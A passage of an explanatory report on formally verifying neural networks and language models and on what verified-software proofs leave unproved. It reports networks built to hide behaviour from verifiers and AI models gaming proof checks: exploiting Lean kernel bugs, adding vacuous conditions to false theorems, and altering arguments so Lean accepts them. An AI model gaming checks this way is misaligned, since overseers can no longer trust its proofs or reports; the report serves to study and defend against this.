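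### Networks with limited sensitivity

An engineer can also build the guarantee into the network's design. A function has *Lipschitz constant* L if moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than L times that distance. Suppose a classifier prefers "cat" to every other class by a margin of at least m, and L is a Lipschitz constant for these margins. The answer can't change for any image within distance ε if

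m > Lε

The engineer computes L once. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that certifying an answer then takes no more computation than running the network once. The engineer can therefore certify new images as they arrive, whereas a branch-and-bound tool may need minutes for each.

Finding a small enough L is difficult. The usual method multiplies the constants of the individual layers, which can badly overestimate L. In our two-neuron network, each of the two layers of weights can stretch distances by up to √2, so the method gives L = 2. The true constant is 1, because the absolute value of x never changes faster than x does. If a ten-layer network had a twofold overestimate at every layer, the result would be about 1,000 times too large.

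*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids most of this loss by using only operations that never increase distances and, where possible, preserve them exactly. Its main weight matrices are *orthogonal*, so they rotate or reflect their inputs without stretching them. To combine information from neighbouring parts of an image, the network shifts some of its numbers sideways. Hu and colleagues trained such networks with one to two billion parameters, whereas most earlier ones had at most 32 million. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the share of images with guaranteed correct answers rose by up to eight percentage points over earlier designs.

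These guarantees cover very small changes. Hu and colleagues measure the distance between two images as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. For 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a typical limit is 0.3. An attacker could then change one pixel by 0.3, or every pixel by about 0.01. The design also leaves out attention, because attention's sensitivity has no simple limit.

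### Proofs about real numbers and networks that round

Most of these tools prove properties of an ideal network that calculates with real numbers. The program that runs the network rounds nearly every result, so it computes a slightly different function. Manino and colleagues give an example with SoftSign, a smooth function that some networks use in place of ReLU:

SoftSign(x) = x / (1 + |x|)

Over the real numbers, a larger x always gives a larger result. In 32-bit arithmetic, x = 15 gives 0.9375, but increasing x to 15.00000286 lowers the result to 0.93749994. A proof over the real numbers that the function never decreases would therefore be correct but would not apply to the program.

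Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that disproved a verifier's claims of robustness. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, investigated how much floating-point error matters in practice. The verifier Murray tested had a machine-checked proof of soundness and calculated with exact fractions, but it treated the network's calculations as exact too, ignoring floating-point rounding. Murray found false guarantees for three normally trained networks, but only for input changes of about two millionths or less. At the usual limits on input changes, a search found no test image with a false guarantee.

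The result was different when an attacker could choose the weights. Murray altered a digit classifier so that its intermediate numbers became very large and cancelled at the end. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a million to 0.03 and then subtracting it gives 0. The verifier assumes real arithmetic, where nothing is lost, so its analysis of the network hardly changed. The altered network was still 98.3% accurate, and the verifier certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found an image within the certified distance that the network classified differently. Rounding is therefore a greater concern for a company that verifies a network downloaded from a stranger than for a company that trained its own.

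Szász and colleagues showed that the damage can be much worse by building networks that behave well in the arithmetic a verifier assumes but badly when the precision or the order of additions is different. Each of the eight verifiers they tested missed the hidden behaviour of at least one network. Some of these verifiers already allow for rounding, using a technique Miné developed for programs like those Astrée analyses. But graphics processors often don't fix the order of additions as a C program does.

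One solution is to fix the order and make the verifier follow it, as the reproducible operators for inference engines would allow. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are then sound for the running network, provided they also use its precision and rounding rules. Murray instead calculates how far rounding can move the result for any input in the region. In outline, the test becomes

m > Lε + E

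where E is the limit on the rounding error. This test rejected every guarantee that the search had disproved, and certified few fewer images on most networks. Murray proved the underlying theory in Rocq, but the program that applies it is ordinary Python without a proof.

One approach is to treat the network as a C program and use a software verifier, since such tools already model floating-point arithmetic. Manino and colleagues tried eight of them on 912 pieces of neural-network code. On average, the tools gave a correct answer for 11% and a wrong answer for 3%, and they couldn't reliably handle more than one layer at a time. A tool that works well on ordinary software may therefore be of little use on neural networks, even though their code is very simple.

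### Why trained weights rarely suggest a domain

In some ways, neural networks are easier to verify as a family of code than flight software. Every ReLU network consists of the same few operations, without loops, pointers or memory allocation. Verification tools never have to find a loop invariant, so they don't need widening. A single abstract domain, which bounds each ReLU between two straight lines, works for millions of different networks.

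Astrée's designers gained most of their precision from knowing what the code was for. For example, they used ellipses to bound the values in digital filters. When a tool fails on a neural network, an engineer can often find the neurons where the bounds became loose, but has no block diagram showing what those neurons do, and the next network may have no similar neurons. The main way to recover precision is therefore to split the problem into cases, which Astrée did only for a few selected functions.

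The competition results support this view. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best tools all combine linear bounds with branch-and-bound on graphics processors, so none of them depends on understanding a particular network. One set of competition problems also shows how little a network's purpose affects the tools. Its designers rewrite a network so that it computes the same function but more of its neurons can switch between positive and negative. This doesn't change whether the property holds, but it makes the property harder to prove or disprove.

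Certified training and LipNeXt build the missing structure into the network. Flight software rules similarly exclude recursion and dynamic memory, but a flight controller can still do its job under those rules, whereas a certified image classifier makes many more mistakes than an uncertified one. The loss of accuracy can still be worthwhile for a small controller with a few physical inputs, especially if the alternative is a network that no regulator will accept. Newcomb and Ochoa reviewed 46 studies in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* and listed limited real-world testing among the main gaps.

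Networks also lack a property to verify that is as useful as the absence of run-time errors is for ordinary programs. Local robustness is easy to state for any classifier, but it guarantees only that the answer doesn't change under small changes to the input, so a network that labels a photograph of a dog as a cat may be provably robust around that photograph.

It can be hard to choose which region of inputs to verify, as in the case of a safety filter for text. One VNN-COMP problem set uses small classifiers that detect, for example, whether someone is asking a chatbot if it is human. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The researchers reword a sentence in several ways and find the smallest box that contains all the resulting lists. Verification tools then check whether the classifier gives the same answer throughout the box. The best tools solved all 1,080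 problems, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for 662. But a counterexample may be a list of numbers that no sentence produces, and a new wording may fall outside the box. The proofs cover the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, but not the much larger language model that produces its input.

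## What can be proved about parts of a large language model

A large language model is also a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, so bound propagation could in principle cover all of it, but the bounds become so loose as they pass through the network that they no longer rule anything out.

### Why bounds become loose in a transformer

An ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, but attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. The model computes a list of numbers called a *query* for the current token and a list called a *key* for each token it can draw on. A token's score is the sum of the products of matching entries in the query and that token's key, up to a constant factor. The *softmax* turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1.

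Suppose one entry q of the query and the matching entry k of the key both lie between −1 and 1. A verifier that uses linear bounds has to cover the curved surface qk with a plane, and two planes fit:

qk ≤ 1 + q − k

qk ≤ 1 − q + k

When q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1. The second plane gives exactly −1, but the first allows values up to 3. When q = −1 and k = 1, the first plane is exact. An earlier verifier always used the same plane. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) blends the two and searches for the best blend for each product. On six-layer networks that judge whether a review is positive, this method proved robustness against changes up to 3.6 times as large as before. But when q and k are both 0, every blend still gives 1, although the product is 0.

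Softmax causes less trouble than multiplication, though it looks harder. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) shows how to find the exact worst case of a softmax-weighted average when a verifier knows only an interval for each score. The average is lowest when the lowest values get their highest possible scores and the rest get their lowest. Once the values are in order, only the cut-off is unknown, so K tokens leave K + 1 cases to try. On small networks that tell handwritten zeros from ones, this method raised the share of correctly classified images with a robustness proof from 20.3% to 77.8%.

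*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that the difficulty comes from the product. The result covers a single *attention head*, one of several attention units that work side by side in a layer. An algorithm can efficiently find the head's exact worst case if the query is fixed, but the problem is NP-hard, even with two tokens, if the query can also vary and each token can be anywhere in a box.

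Proved bounds get looser as a network gets deeper. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) shows how large the effect can be. A transformer with 145 million parameters and a proved Lipschitz constant below 10 reached only 21% accuracy on internet text. Matching an ordinary model's 39.4% meant letting the proved constant rise to 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to be useful in practice.

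Memory is also a constraint because standard tools keep the weights and bound coefficients on a single graphics processor. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) tests two ways of using two processors. One left the bounds unchanged but reduced peak memory by only 34–39%. The other halved peak memory by using plain intervals in some places, which changed the bounds by up to 6 in one network and by nearly 800 in a deeper one.

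Text also makes it hard to choose a region of inputs. GPT-2 (2019) has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound verifier that can only run the model may have to try every prompt. Most researchers instead consider small changes to the *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model.

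### The largest models so far

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied this approach to the whole of the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters. For 50 prompts, they checked whether the most likely next token stays the same when every number in the embeddings can change by up to ε. They certified 98% of the prompts for ε = 0.0005, 92% for 0.001 and 40% for 0.002.

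These certificates aren't strict proofs because they rely on an estimated error. The method replaces the network with a linear approximation, estimates the approximation error from a sample of changed inputs, and doubles that estimate as a safety margin. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the estimate by 1.5 instead, they certified two cases in which an attack then changed the predicted token. Doubling removed the known failures, but it can't rule out others. They also give a proved upper limit on the approximation error, but on a four-layer toy model it was up to about 2,000 times as large as the estimate.

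| Model | Property | Result | Strict proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment classifiers with up to six layers (Liu and colleagues) | Same answer when one word's embedding changes slightly | Changes up to 3.6 times as large as before | Yes |
| Single attention heads of GPT-2, 124 million parameters (Ataei) | Limit on the head's output | Typically 4 to 20 times tighter than linear bound propagation | Yes |
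| Transformer with 145 million parameters, trained for low sensitivity | Lipschitz constant below 10 | 21% accuracy | Yes |
| All of GPT-2, 124 million parameters (Zhang and colleagues) | Same next token | 40–98% of prompts | No |
| GPT-2 medium, 355 million parameters (Zhang and colleagues) | Same most-attended token in the second layer | 41% of cases | No |

Even a strict proof of the GPT-2 result would cover very little text. According to Zhang and colleagues, changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different token. The region around each prompt therefore contains no other prompt, and running the model once would show its prediction for that prompt.

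Even a better verifier would need a precisely defined property to prove, and nobody has a precise definition of honesty. Whether a model is honest when it says "The meeting is on Tuesday" depends on what it has learned about the meeting, and perhaps on what it internally represents as true. Researchers have therefore turned to properties that a program can check.

### Guaranteeing the form of an output

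A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and ordinary software then picks a token. In *grammar-restricted decoding*, this software first removes every token that would break a chosen grammar and rescales the remaining probabilities. If the only valid answers are `{"approve": true}` and `{"approve": false}`, then after the colon the software allows only tokens that lead to `true` or `false`.

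The proof uses a simple invariant, which is that the text so far is the beginning of at least one valid answer. Every allowed token preserves it, so any answer that finishes before a length limit cuts it off is valid. The proof doesn't depend on the model's weights, so an engineer only has to verify the decoding software. An action layer can then rely on receiving requests it can read.

The content can still be wrong, and the restriction can make it worse. Suppose that, without the grammar, the model would answer "unclear" with probability 0.90, `true` with 0.06 and `false` with 0.04. If the grammar allows only `true` and `false`, the probability of `true` becomes 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.04), so the application receives a well-formed approval 60% of the time. Adding "unclear" to the grammar would solve this problem, but no grammar can specify that an approval must be justified.

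### Bounding the probability of a bad answer

People who download a model's weights can remove any software that restricts its output. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) therefore proves limits on the model's own probabilities. Given one prompt and a rule that a program can check, the tool bounds the probability that the model's answer obeys the rule.

The possible answers to a prompt form a tree in which each branch adds a token. The probability of reaching any point is the product of the token probabilities along the way. BEAVER starts from the empty answer and repeatedly takes the most probable answer, finished or unfinished, that it hasn't yet processed. If the answer is unfinished, one run of the model gives the probability of every possible next token. If it is finished, a checker determines whether it obeys the rule.

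Suppose a prompt asks for Ann's private email address, the rule forbids revealing it, and answers have at most two tokens. The model's first token is "Sorry" with probability 0.5, "ann" with probability 0.4, and something else with probability 0.1. After "Sorry", it stops with probability 0.9. After "ann", it adds "@firm.com" with probability 0.75, completing the real address.

| Step | Obeys the rule | Breaks the rule | Not yet known |
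|---|---|---|---|
| Expand the empty answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Expand "Sorry" and check the finished answer | 0.45 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Expand "ann" and check "ann@firm.com" | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The probability of obeying the rule is at least 0.45, and at most 0.70, which is the value if all the unknown answers obey. These limits are sound no matter when BEAVER stops. BEAVER also works in the most efficient order possible for settling every answer above a chosen probability. An answer is never more probable than its beginning, so any tool of this kind must expand every unfinished answer above that probability, and BEAVER expands only those.

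A simpler approach is to sample answers and count the bad ones. If 1,000 sampled answers all obey the rule, a 99% confidence interval for the probability of breaking it runs from 0 to about 0.5%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to prove a lower limit above zero on that probability. The method steers a search towards harmful answers and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. The sum is a sound lower limit however the answers were found, but it can't show that a prompt is safe, only that it is dangerous.

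Wadhwa and colleagues tested BEAVER on five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. They called a prompt safe if the model obeys the rule with probability at least 90%, and risky otherwise. For a rule against toxic text, BEAVER proved 279 of 300 prompts risky and one safe for Llama-3.3-70B. Another sound method, based on sampling, proved only 34 risky with the same computing budget. For the much smaller Qwen3-4B, BEAVER proved 54 risky and 142 safe. Each prompt took about two minutes.

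BEAVER was also applied to models that write out their reasoning before answering. Among cases where the code drafted in the reasoning passed a security check, BEAVER still proved the final answer risky in 22% for one model and 49% for another, so checking the reasoning alone would have missed the problem.

The answers in these tests had at most 32 tokens, and longer answers are much harder to verify. If the most likely token always has probability 0.9, then after 66 tokens even the most likely answer has a probability below 0.001, the level at which BEAVER stopped in the toxicity test. Almost all the probability would remain unknown. The proofs also depend on the checker, which for toxicity was another neural network. BEAVER therefore proved how often that network would label an answer toxic, which may differ from how often a person would.

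### Classifiers that read a model's activations

Developers can also monitor a model with a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes in its middle layers. A linear probe works like a single neuron: it computes Σ wᵢhᵢ + b from the activations hᵢ and raises a warning if this total is positive. If each activation can change by up to ε, the lowest possible total is

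Σ wᵢhᵢ + b − ε Σ |wᵢ|

For example, take two activations of 3 and 1, weights of 2 and −1, and b = −2. The total is 3. If each activation can change by up to 0.5, the total can fall by at most 0.5 × (2 + 1) = 1.5, so the probe raises a warning throughout the region. Bound propagation can handle probes with a few layers in the same way.

It is much harder to say which texts the region represents. To prove that a probe detects every request for help with fraud, we would need a region that contains the activations of all such requests. We would have to define those requests and then bound the language model's activations up to the layer the probe reads, which brings back the problems of attention, depth and text.

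Zhang and colleagues tried more realistic regions in a study of attention heads in BERT-tiny, a model with 4.4 million parameters. They built each one around five paraphrases of a sentence, making each region up to 3,500 times as wide as their usual one. Their method certified both first-layer heads almost completely for the small regions, but for the wide ones it could prove in only 0–57% of cases that the most-attended token stayed the same.

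*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) includes similar claims about small circuits, such as the claim that a decision stays the same under every small change at a chosen point inside the network. The researchers found it hard to extract verifiable circuits from trained models, so they built verifiable ones instead.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out what the parts of a trained network do. Astrée's designers had this kind of knowledge about flight software. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used it to shorten proofs about tiny transformers with one layer and one attention head. Each model receives four numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest.

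The models attend more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention.

Running a model on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) sequences gives its exact accuracy. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. In the sequence 12, 50, 31, 7, the last number has a special role because it supplies the query. If the model correctly outputs 50 for every sequence that ends in 7 and contains 50 and copies of at most one other number from the original, it must also be correct for the original, because its output there is a mixture of its outputs for the simpler sequences. Checking sequences with at most three different numbers is therefore enough. Still shorter proofs bound different parts of the model separately and combine the bounds.

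| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also bound parts of the model separately | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining the bounds | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

The first shortcut needs about four million times less arithmetic and loses fewer than five percentage points, while the next reduces the arithmetic by only another factor of 16 but loses 25 points.

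The trouble comes from the small parts of the weights that the explanation leaves out. Their effects mostly cancel in practice, but a short proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues separately simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores in a single-layer model, the assumed error became orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof guaranteed nothing.

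Later work improved the explanations of models more than it increased the size of the models. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) reports that a better explanation of networks trained on an algebra problem gave shorter proofs of tighter bounds. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) adds a formal proof of how a ReLU layer helps compute sums. The models of Gross and colleagues had no such layer. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes an automatic search for circuits with guarantees that hold throughout a region of inputs. However, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that compact proofs and verified circuit discovery still work only on small models.

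### Every input, a distribution or a sample

The four-number task also shows how much guarantees can differ in strength. The strongest would be a proof that a model is right for every sequence, which would hold even if an attacker chose the numbers. No such proof is possible for an average model in the study, because it gets about 0.08% of sequences wrong, or roughly 13,000.

A weaker claim is that the model is right at least 95.3% of the time when all sequences are equally likely. The shorter proof establishes this with certainty, but it allows for almost 800,000 wrong answers, which an attacker could look for. The guarantee also depends on all sequences being equally likely. Gross and colleagues found that the copying step is unreliable for numbers below about 7. Only 2,401 sequences consist entirely of such numbers, so a model could be more than 99.98% accurate overall and still give a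 wrong answer every time to a user who enters only small numbers.

We could also test the model on 10,000 random sequences. If it got 9,992 right, a 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would run from 99.84% to 99.97%. This is much tighter than the 95.3% bound. But about one in twenty intervals calculated this way will miss the true value, and the result still applies only to the distribution we sampled from.

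Statistical certifiers for language models produce intervals of this last kind. Moon and Varshney mention C³LLM, which estimates the risk that a multi-turn conversation goes wrong, and Lumos, a language for describing the distribution of prompts to test. Wadhwa and colleagues combine sampling with proof. They draw 300 prompts at random from a large collection of attacks and use BEAVER to prove which are risky. For a rule against revealing leaked email addresses, they conclude with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the collection is risky for each of the five models.

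This result is useful when considering an attacker because it is a lower limit on the danger, and anyone can use the prompts in the collection. An upper limit for the same collection would be much less reassuring, because an attacker can write a prompt outside it.

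## What a correct proof about a component leaves unproved

Suppose we have a machine-checked proof that the payment loop in an action layer never spends more than $100. An agent could still overspend, and the cause could be in any of five places.

| Where the gap lies | How the agent could overspend |
|---|---|
| Specification | The theorem limits the variable `spent` instead of the money that leaves the account |
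| Environment assumption | The bank's software repeats a payment after a network error, so the money leaves twice |
| Machine model | A hardware fault changes `spent` in memory from 90 to 26, which can't happen in the model |
| Proof checker | A bug lets the checker accept an invalid proof about a faulty loop |
| Later changes | A developer adds refunds to the loop after finishing the proof |

### Sixteen bugs in verified servers

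A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several servers so that it can keep running when one crashes. The protocols that keep the copies consistent are hard to implement. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) studied IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three implementations with machine-checked proofs. They read the code, ran it under simulated network and disk failures, and found 16 bugs.

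| Location of the bug | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Code that connects the protocol to the network, disk and memory | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for protocol bugs. In four unverified systems, users and developers had reported 12 protocol bugs in one year. The two groups can't be compared directly because the verified systems were research prototypes with far fewer features. Still, the proofs seem to have worked for the parts of the systems they covered.

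Most of the bugs came from false assumptions about the environment. Chapar, for example, is meant to ensure that nobody sees an effect without its cause. In one test, a client set a value to "NA" and then to "Request". A second client read "Request" and wrote "Reply" elsewhere. The network then delivered the first update a second time, and a server reapplied it, so a third client saw the reply but found "NA" where the request should have been. The protocol assumes a reliable network, but the unverified code sent messages over UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate them.

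IronFleet's specification omitted a protection that its code provided. If a client asks a server to add 1 to a counter, gets no reply and sends the request again, IronFleet recognises the duplicate and adds 1 only once. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this protection by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and didn't consider it a bug, because their definition of consistency doesn't require a server to ignore duplicates. An application programmer using the more common definition would have wrongly expected the specification to guarantee that protection.

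Verdi's proof didn't rule out one crash because its model of the machine omitted the limit on stack memory. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another listed the missing requests using a function generated from verified code. The function called itself once for each request, and each call used some stack memory, so the second server ran out and crashed. The lagging server could crash the others one after another in this way.

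IronFleet's verification tools could also approve any program, even one that asserted something false. The build tool stopped reading the verifier's output after the line with the number of errors, so it missed a later line reporting that the prover had crashed. The prover supplied with IronFleet did crash, because its developers had packaged a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries.

### Verified compilers and compression tools

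Compilers show a similar pattern. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) built Csmith, which generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and looked for differences in their output. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs in 11 compilers, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC.

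The verified compiler CompCert was one of the 11. Six of its bugs silently produced wrong programs, and all six were in its front end, an unverified part that processes the C source code. One affected a function with this line:

```
return -1 <= (1 && x);
```

The expression in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the function should return 1, but when compiled with CompCert it returned 0. After receiving these reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover more of the front end.

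Two more bugs came from the model of the PowerPC processor. CompCert could generate an instruction containing the number −44,432, but the instruction's 16-bit field for this number can't hold anything below −32,768. The model left out this limit because the developers expected the assembler, the next tool in the chain, to reject such numbers. The assembler did reject them, so the user got an error message instead of a faulty program.

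Csmith found bugs in the optimising middle stage of every other compiler it tested, but none in CompCert's after about six years of processor time. This is strong evidence for the value of the proof, since Csmith was designed to test that stage. However, Csmith's test programs contained no floating-point numbers or recursion, so it could have missed bugs that involve them.

Yang and colleagues also documented a failure caused by a later change, though in an unverified compiler. The GCC in one release of Ubuntu Linux evaluated the comparison 1 > 255 as true when the two numbers had different types. The original GCC didn't have this bug, but Ubuntu's version included many changes. A correct proof about the original wouldn't have covered Ubuntu's version.

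In a more recent test, described in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes removed the proofs and documentation from lean-zip, a verified compression program, and asked Claude to attack the code without telling it that the code had been verified. About 106 million fuzzing runs found no memory errors in the verified code.

They did find two bugs elsewhere. The first was in an unverified part of lean-zip, the code that reads ZIP archives. A 156-byte file could be labelled as containing several exabytes of data, and the program would try to reserve that much memory and crash.

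The second was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes, a sum it calculated in 64-bit arithmetic. When n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wrapped around to 23. The program could then write a lot of data into a 23-byte space. The developers of Lean (2026) fixed this by making such requests fail with an out-of-memory error.

### When the proof checker is wrong

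On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted it even though it was invalid, because it exploited a mistake in Lean's *kernel*, the small program that checks every proof (de Moura 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*).

Lean's users can define new data types with parameters. To check certain definitions, the kernel builds a simplified version of the type. This version left out any parameter the data never used, so the kernel never checked what the user had put there. By putting a meaningless expression there, a user could prove False, a statement that implies every other statement. Three days after Kumar's publication, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour.

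Careful users also check important proofs with nanoda, an independent kernel written in another programming language. Nanoda didn't have the same bug, but a week-old version accepted the disproof because of an unrelated bug. The part of the disproof that Lean's kernel never inspected contained an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen a report of the nanoda bug.

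Paulson (2026) argued in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that the episode undermined the case for independent checkers, and said he knew of no instance where one had caught an error missed by a proof assistant's own kernel. Two days later, de Moura gave counterexamples. An OpenAI researcher had used an AI system to find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. But Lean's release notes from that August (Lean, 2026) describe another invalid proof that both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted. An independent checker therefore reduces the risk of accepting an invalid proof but doesn't eliminate it.

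Other flaws lay outside the kernel's logic. Lean counts the references to each piece of data so that it can free memory that is no longer in use. On a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, a user could make this counter overflow, corrupt the kernel's memory and possibly obtain a proof of False. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how a flaw in a function for cutting up text made Lean appear to accept a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

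An honest mistake in a proof is very unlikely to trigger bugs like these. Kumar's bug, for example, could be reached only by sending a definition directly to the kernel, since Lean's usual interface would have rejected it. The danger is greater when the proof is written by an AI model whose only goal is to get it accepted, because the model may find and use such a bug.

Lean's developers have responded by verifying the checker too. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude, under close human supervision, wrote a new kernel called con-leche and proved it consistent. This rules out programming mistakes in con-leche's own code, but not in the compiler and runtime it depends on. To guard against those, the developers used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. Rust's compiler is unlikely to have exactly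 the same bug as Lean's. The proof of con-leche still assumes that set theory is consistent, and the official Lean kernel checked that proof.

### When a model writes the specification as well

Tolmach and Klaus think that exercises like Boris Cherny's, in which Claude formalised Anthropic's agent toolkit, are good at finding bugs because writing a formal description requires making every assumption explicit. A developer can also confirm each bug by looking at the code, so the fix is useful even if the formal description is poor.

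A poor description matters much more to someone who wants to show that no bugs remain. A model that reads a program and describes it in Lean may leave out what happens after an error, and the proofs will still succeed. Tolmach and Klaus cite a test that asked Claude to describe etcd, a widely used distributed database. Claude essentially produced the textbook version of etcd's protocol, which passed every check but bore little resemblance to etcd's code. Such descriptions by leading models scored nearly 100% for correct syntax and about 46% for agreement with the real program.

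A model can also change the claim it is supposed to prove. One test included the deliberately false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. A model trained to translate mathematics into Lean added the condition that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the theorem covers no cases, and Lean will accept a proof that 3ˣ⁺² equals 51 or any other value. In another study, 89.5% of an AI agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics were valid Lean, but only 60.5% had the right meaning.

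Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who writes the blog Xena, recommends asking several questions about any AI-written Lean proof, starting with whether the Lean statement matches the informal one. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and about 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. In around 38 cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with a Lean proof could easily assume that the proof covered the main theorem.

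Comparing the statements can take a lot of work. An AI system built by the company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully, and considers the proof's existence the best evidence that they are right. This makes sense for a classification, because leaving out a group would make the theorem false and so impossible to prove. Software specifications often lack this protection, since a mistake that weakens a specification makes it easier to prove.

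Buzzard then asks whether the code compiles. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory trying to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so Anthropic had to lend Buzzard a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Few people can repeat a check of that size themselves.

Even when the statements match, the Lean proof may use a different argument from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. They warn that a model may alter an argument while translating it so that Lean accepts the result. Engineers could face the same problem with a written explanation of why a program is safe. A valid Lean proof that the program is safe wouldn't show that the explanation is right, and they would consult the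 explanation when changing the program.

### Naming the property and the trusted base

Keles argues that people should stop saying "formally verified software" and instead name the properties they have proved and everything the proof assumes. When verification was rare, reviewers examined each project closely and the researchers' reputations depended on the result, so readers could trust that the properties were worthwhile. Keles guesses that because of AI there is now a thousand times as much "formally verified" software, far more than reviewers can examine.

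The phrase also encourages people to believe more than a proof can support. Anyone can check a bug report by reproducing the bug, but a proof covers every case, so a single mistake in a definition or in the machine model may invalidate the whole claim. For some software, nobody can state a complete definition of correctness. Keles compares a database to a car's engine, which engineers can specify precisely, and a user interface to the car's seat, whose comfort depends on who sits in it.

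A dispute in February 2026 shows how the word "verified" can mislead. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) reports five vulnerabilities in CE Labs's cryptographic libraries. CE Labs replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Both can be right, because only parts of the libraries are verified, but customers told only that the libraries were "verified" wouldn't have known which parts to worry about.

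For lean-zip, a claim in Keles's style might be: "For any data smaller than a gigabyte, decompressing the compressed data returns the original, assuming that Lean's compiler and runtime work correctly." Neither bug that Claude found contradicts this claim. A tester can also tell from the wording that the next places to look are the runtime and any part of the program that does something other than compress and decompress.

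### Remedies and what they leave open

A reviewer who didn't write a specification can catch mistakes in it. But the dispute over IronFleet shows that experts can read the same specification with different definitions in mind. AI reviewers can also help, but Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which such reviewers missed a quarter of the faults in specifications written by language models.

Developers can also test whether a specification rejects bad programs, as DeepMind did by restoring two old bugs to Signal's code. Fonseca and colleagues automated this with a tool that disables random pieces of a program and runs the verifier again. If verification still succeeds, the specification may not require what the disabled code did. The tool rediscovered the gap concerning duplicate requests in IronFleet after an average of 18 attempts for one function, 377 for another and 8,015 for a third. A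 person still has to interpret each result, because disabling code that only makes a program faster should leave the proof intact. The method also can't reveal a requirement that the developers left out of both the specification and the program.

Another approach is to prove consequences of the specification and see whether they look reasonable. Fonseca and colleagues combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that a single request to add 1 could leave the counter at any value. A reader can see that this is wrong without understanding the protocol, but the approach depends on someone thinking of the right consequence to test.

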